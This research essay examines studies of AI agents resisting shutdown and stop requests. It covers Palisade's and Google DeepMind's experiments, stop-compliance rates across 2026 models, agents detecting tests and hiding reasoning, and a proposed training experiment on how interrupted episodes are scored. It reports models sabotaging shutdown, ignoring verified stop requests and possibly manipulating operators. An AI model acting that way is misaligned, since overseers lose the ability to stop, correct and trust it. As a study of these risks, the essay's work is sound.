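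Palisade's larger follow-up, by Schlatter and colleagues, tested 13 models with varied instructions. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to allow it. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instructions made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

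*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, notes that most models resisted more often when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction into the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which rank above the user's, so the move would be expected to reduce resistance.

A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated this version with o4-mini. The model resisted in 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. The gap is about two standard errors, so chance could explain it. The basic effect clearly also occurs on computers other than Palisade's.

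Thorstad doubts that these results show a widespread problem. They come from one artificial task in which continuing did no harm, and once the user had asked for compliance, most of the resistance came from Grok 4.

### How much the instructions explain

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation for the resistance. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. The company's interpretability team rebuilt the environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

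| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's rates because Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately allowing the shutdown as non-compliance, including attempts to save results or submit answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 samples under each of the last three conditions.

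Palisade found that clearer instructions did not remove all resistance. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified wording in its own environment and found that it worked less well than the team's own version. The team did not test Grok 4, so it is unknown whether the team's wording would have eliminated the last 2% of resistance. In the BlueDot replication, which used similar wording, o4-mini showed no resistance in 100 runs, although the true rate could be as high as 3%.

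In an online discussion of the results, a critic argued that explicit instructions outweigh, but do not remove, the model's reasoning that shutdown would get in the way of its goal. The critic expected this reasoning to become stronger with more training on long tasks. One of the researchers replied that a model could produce these results just by following instructions and noticing that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task. Palisade's researchers attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete the task, and do not claim that the models wanted to survive.

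Zero scoring would strengthen that kind of drive. An agent trained under completion pressure can lose reward only before it submits its answers, so it should comply with a shutdown that arrives after submission, as all three models did. It should also comply when the instructions give shutdown priority, if it expects scoring to reflect those instructions. The attempts to submit early also resemble behavior that training under a turn limit rewards. But a model that was only trying to do what the user asked would behave the same way, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned this behavior from zero scoring or were just obeying the first instruction.

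### Compliance rates in 2026

In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues published the broadest current measurements, made by inserting 63,000 stop requests into recorded sessions. Each of seven models received 3,000 requests in each of three settings: bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and real developers' sessions with coding agents from SWE-chat. The agents could check whether a request was genuine. The table shows how often each model failed to comply.

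| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

On average, most models stop nearly every time when they can verify the request, but some comply less often in particular settings. In SWE-chat, Qwen did not comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, and Kimi did not comply with 7.4% of requests that cited a production emergency. Kimi's noncompliance rate on command-line tasks rose from 3.9% to 29.1% when it had no way to verify requests.

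Doubt about the source explains only some of the failures. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the agent received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of these failures may be harmless, since 18.5% of all non-compliant responses in SWE-chat accepted the request but used the command for postponing it.

Biyani and colleagues also had another model classify the reasons agents gave. The reason was "task comes first" or "nearly finished" in 26% of the failures on SWE-bench Verified, 27% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 34% in SWE-chat. Completion pressure would encourage such reasons, but an agent might also give them simply because someone had assigned it a task. On SWE-bench Verified, agents gave no reason in 52% of the failures.

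If expected reward drove the behaviour, agents would resist more near the end of a task that was going well. On SWE-bench Verified, the failure rate rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the session to 1.2% in the last, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. But on Terminal-Bench 2, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Qwen often dismissed early requests on Terminal-Bench 2 as suspicious, but did so much less later. The rate in SWE-chat hardly changed with position. Only the SWE-bench Verified results fit the prediction, and position in a recording is only a rough guide to how close the agent is to success.

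These tests cover only how an agent responds once it has been asked to stop. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. Their agents also had no opportunity to interfere with a shutdown mechanism. The difference between 72% for Grok 4 in Palisade's test and at most 0.4% for Grok 4.6 in these tests therefore doesn't measure how much the newer model has improved.

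OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags can cover many kinds of behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often Astra complies with requests to stop. OpenAI also cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove that the model is reliable in every setting.

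### Why a finished model cannot reveal the cause

Outside testers rarely know how a model's training scored interruptions. Models from different companies also differ in their data, tasks and safety training, so a higher rate for one model is weak evidence about its reward rules. A comparison that includes Qwen could easily mislead. In Alibaba's published account of training on long tasks, Wang and colleagues describe scoring unfinished work after a timeout instead of giving it 0. But the Qwen 3.8 model they discuss is much larger than the one in the table, and their account does not establish how Alibaba trained the smaller model.

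A low rate of resistance doesn't show that zero scoring is harmless either. A developer may have trained an agent under strong pressure to complete tasks and later taught it to obey stop requests. The agent would then do well on familiar requests, and the earlier training might affect its behavior only when a request is unusual.

Comparing versions of a model from before and after training removes the differences between companies, but it doesn't separate the effect of zero reward for interrupted episodes from the training's other effects. In 2023, Perez and colleagues found that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). Their evidence came from questionnaires, and training on human feedback usually rewards single answers that people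 like, so zero scores for interrupted agent episodes are unlikely to have caused the increase. The later version of o3 that broke more promises in Højmark and colleagues' tests had gone through a whole programme of capability training, and the treatment of interruptions was at most one part of it.

Testers without access to the training records can check whether an agent's behaviour depends on the score it expects by sending the same stop request with different statements about how stopping affects the score. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes a similar test of multi-stage data analysis, where an agent should stop by itself if an earlier requirement has failed. One version of the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that invalid work would earn no credit. This raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops from 23% to 79%, but lowered its rate of correct continuations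 from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of correct stops stayed at 23%, and 12 of the 13 agents still stopped correctly less than half the time.

No person asked these agents to stop, and the instructions both gave permission and changed the expected score. If a similar test with stop requests produced a large change in behavior, that would suggest the agent had learned to expect little credit for stopping. It would not show whether this expectation came from zero scoring or from the common assumption that unfinished work earns nothing.

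### When the agent suspects a test

Recognising a test may make a model either more likely or less likely to accept being stopped. It might obey because it expects the tester to want obedience. But in Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini often considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. If it were, getting past the message would look like the real task.

The team used a model to look for this idea in Gemini's written reasoning. It appeared in 33% of the non-compliant episodes when the instructions did not mention shutdown, and in 89% when they said to allow it. Only 16% of episodes with the instruction to allow shutdown were non-compliant, so fewer than 2% were non-compliant and showed no sign of this suspicion. Most of the remaining resistance may therefore be weak evidence of how Gemini would treat a shutdown it believed was real.

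Inserting requests into real work makes a test less obvious, but the request itself can give it away. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation:

| Source of the session | Before the stop request | With the stop request and response |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
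| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |

SWE-chat's score of 0.788 is high, but the same judges gave genuine deployment transcripts in a reference set an average of 0.807, so the developers' sessions looked about as realistic as actual use. Requests also looked less like tests later in a session, with the average score falling from 0.85 for early requests to 0.74 near the end. The judges were not the models under test, which may notice different clues.

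An agent may recognize a test without saying so, so discarding every transcript that mentions one isn't enough. Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts without such comments, but warns that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Agents' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

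### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the score of interrupted episodes and then measures how language-model agents respond to stop requests. The closest experiment is in the first version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, where Cullen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under two different rewards. One was the value of a coin, which was always higher if the model chose to extend its time. The other was DReST, their reward for neutrality about episode length.

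After training with the ordinary reward, the model influenced a human overseer in 91% of test prompts, compared with 47% after DReST. This shows that the way training rewards episode length can affect how a model treats oversight, but nothing interrupted the model during training. The paper's later experiments used larger models and compared DReST with no additional training, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from that of fine-tuning in general.

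The smallest experiment to answer the question about zero scoring would train two copies of one open model on the same coding tasks, with the same turn limit and no stop requests. At the start of training, the limit should stop about 20% of episodes, so that their score affects what the model learns. In one run, interrupted episodes earn 0. In the other, the program lets each interrupted episode continue under a higher limit and gives it the score of the finished work, but trains only on the actions before the cut-off. Both runs therefore learn from the actions before the cut-off, but with different values of k. If 30% of the continued episodes succeed, k is 0.3 in the second run, and an agent gains nothing on average by getting past the limit.

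Developers would then send stop requests to the starting model and both trained agents in the same recorded sessions, because in separate sessions an agent that had learned to work faster might be closer to finishing when the request arrived. Biyani and colleagues used shared recordings for SWE-chat but separate ones for each model on the two benchmarks. The requests should include plain stops, cancelled tasks and budget warnings. Some sessions should instead contain a harmless change of instructions, to identify an agent that ignores every mid-task message. A separate sandbox could test whether the agents interfere with a simulated stop mechanism. Developers should also compare how often each agent mentions being tested, because the two training runs might affect this differently.

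If two agents had true failure rates of 2% and 4%, developers would need about 1,100 independent requests per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Chance variation between training runs is a bigger problem. When Cullen and colleagues repeated their later training five times, the average probability of paying to influence shutdown had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points for Qwen and 6.8 for Llama. At that level of variation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points for Qwen and 10 for Llama, even if k had no effect. Five runs with each score would reduce these to about 2.6 and 4.3 points.

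The table shows how to interpret some possible results, using invented failure rates and assuming enough repeated runs to rule out chance:

| Before training | After zero scoring | After fair scoring | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18% | 4% | Zero scoring made the agent resist more |
| 3% | 18% | 18% | Training made it resist more, but the score was not the reason |
| 18% | 14% | 3% | Training reduced resistance, but much less with zero scoring |
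| 3% | 3% | 3% | Neither run changed the response to these requests |

The last result would not rule out an effect in larger models or after more varied training. Neither run contains stop requests, so the experiment measures only how what agents learn from limits carries over to such requests. To measure what agents learn from stop requests directly, developers could add them to 1% of episodes in two further runs. An agent that complied would receive a reward of 0 in one run and its expected reward in the other. In both runs, an agent that carried on would receive its normal task reward.
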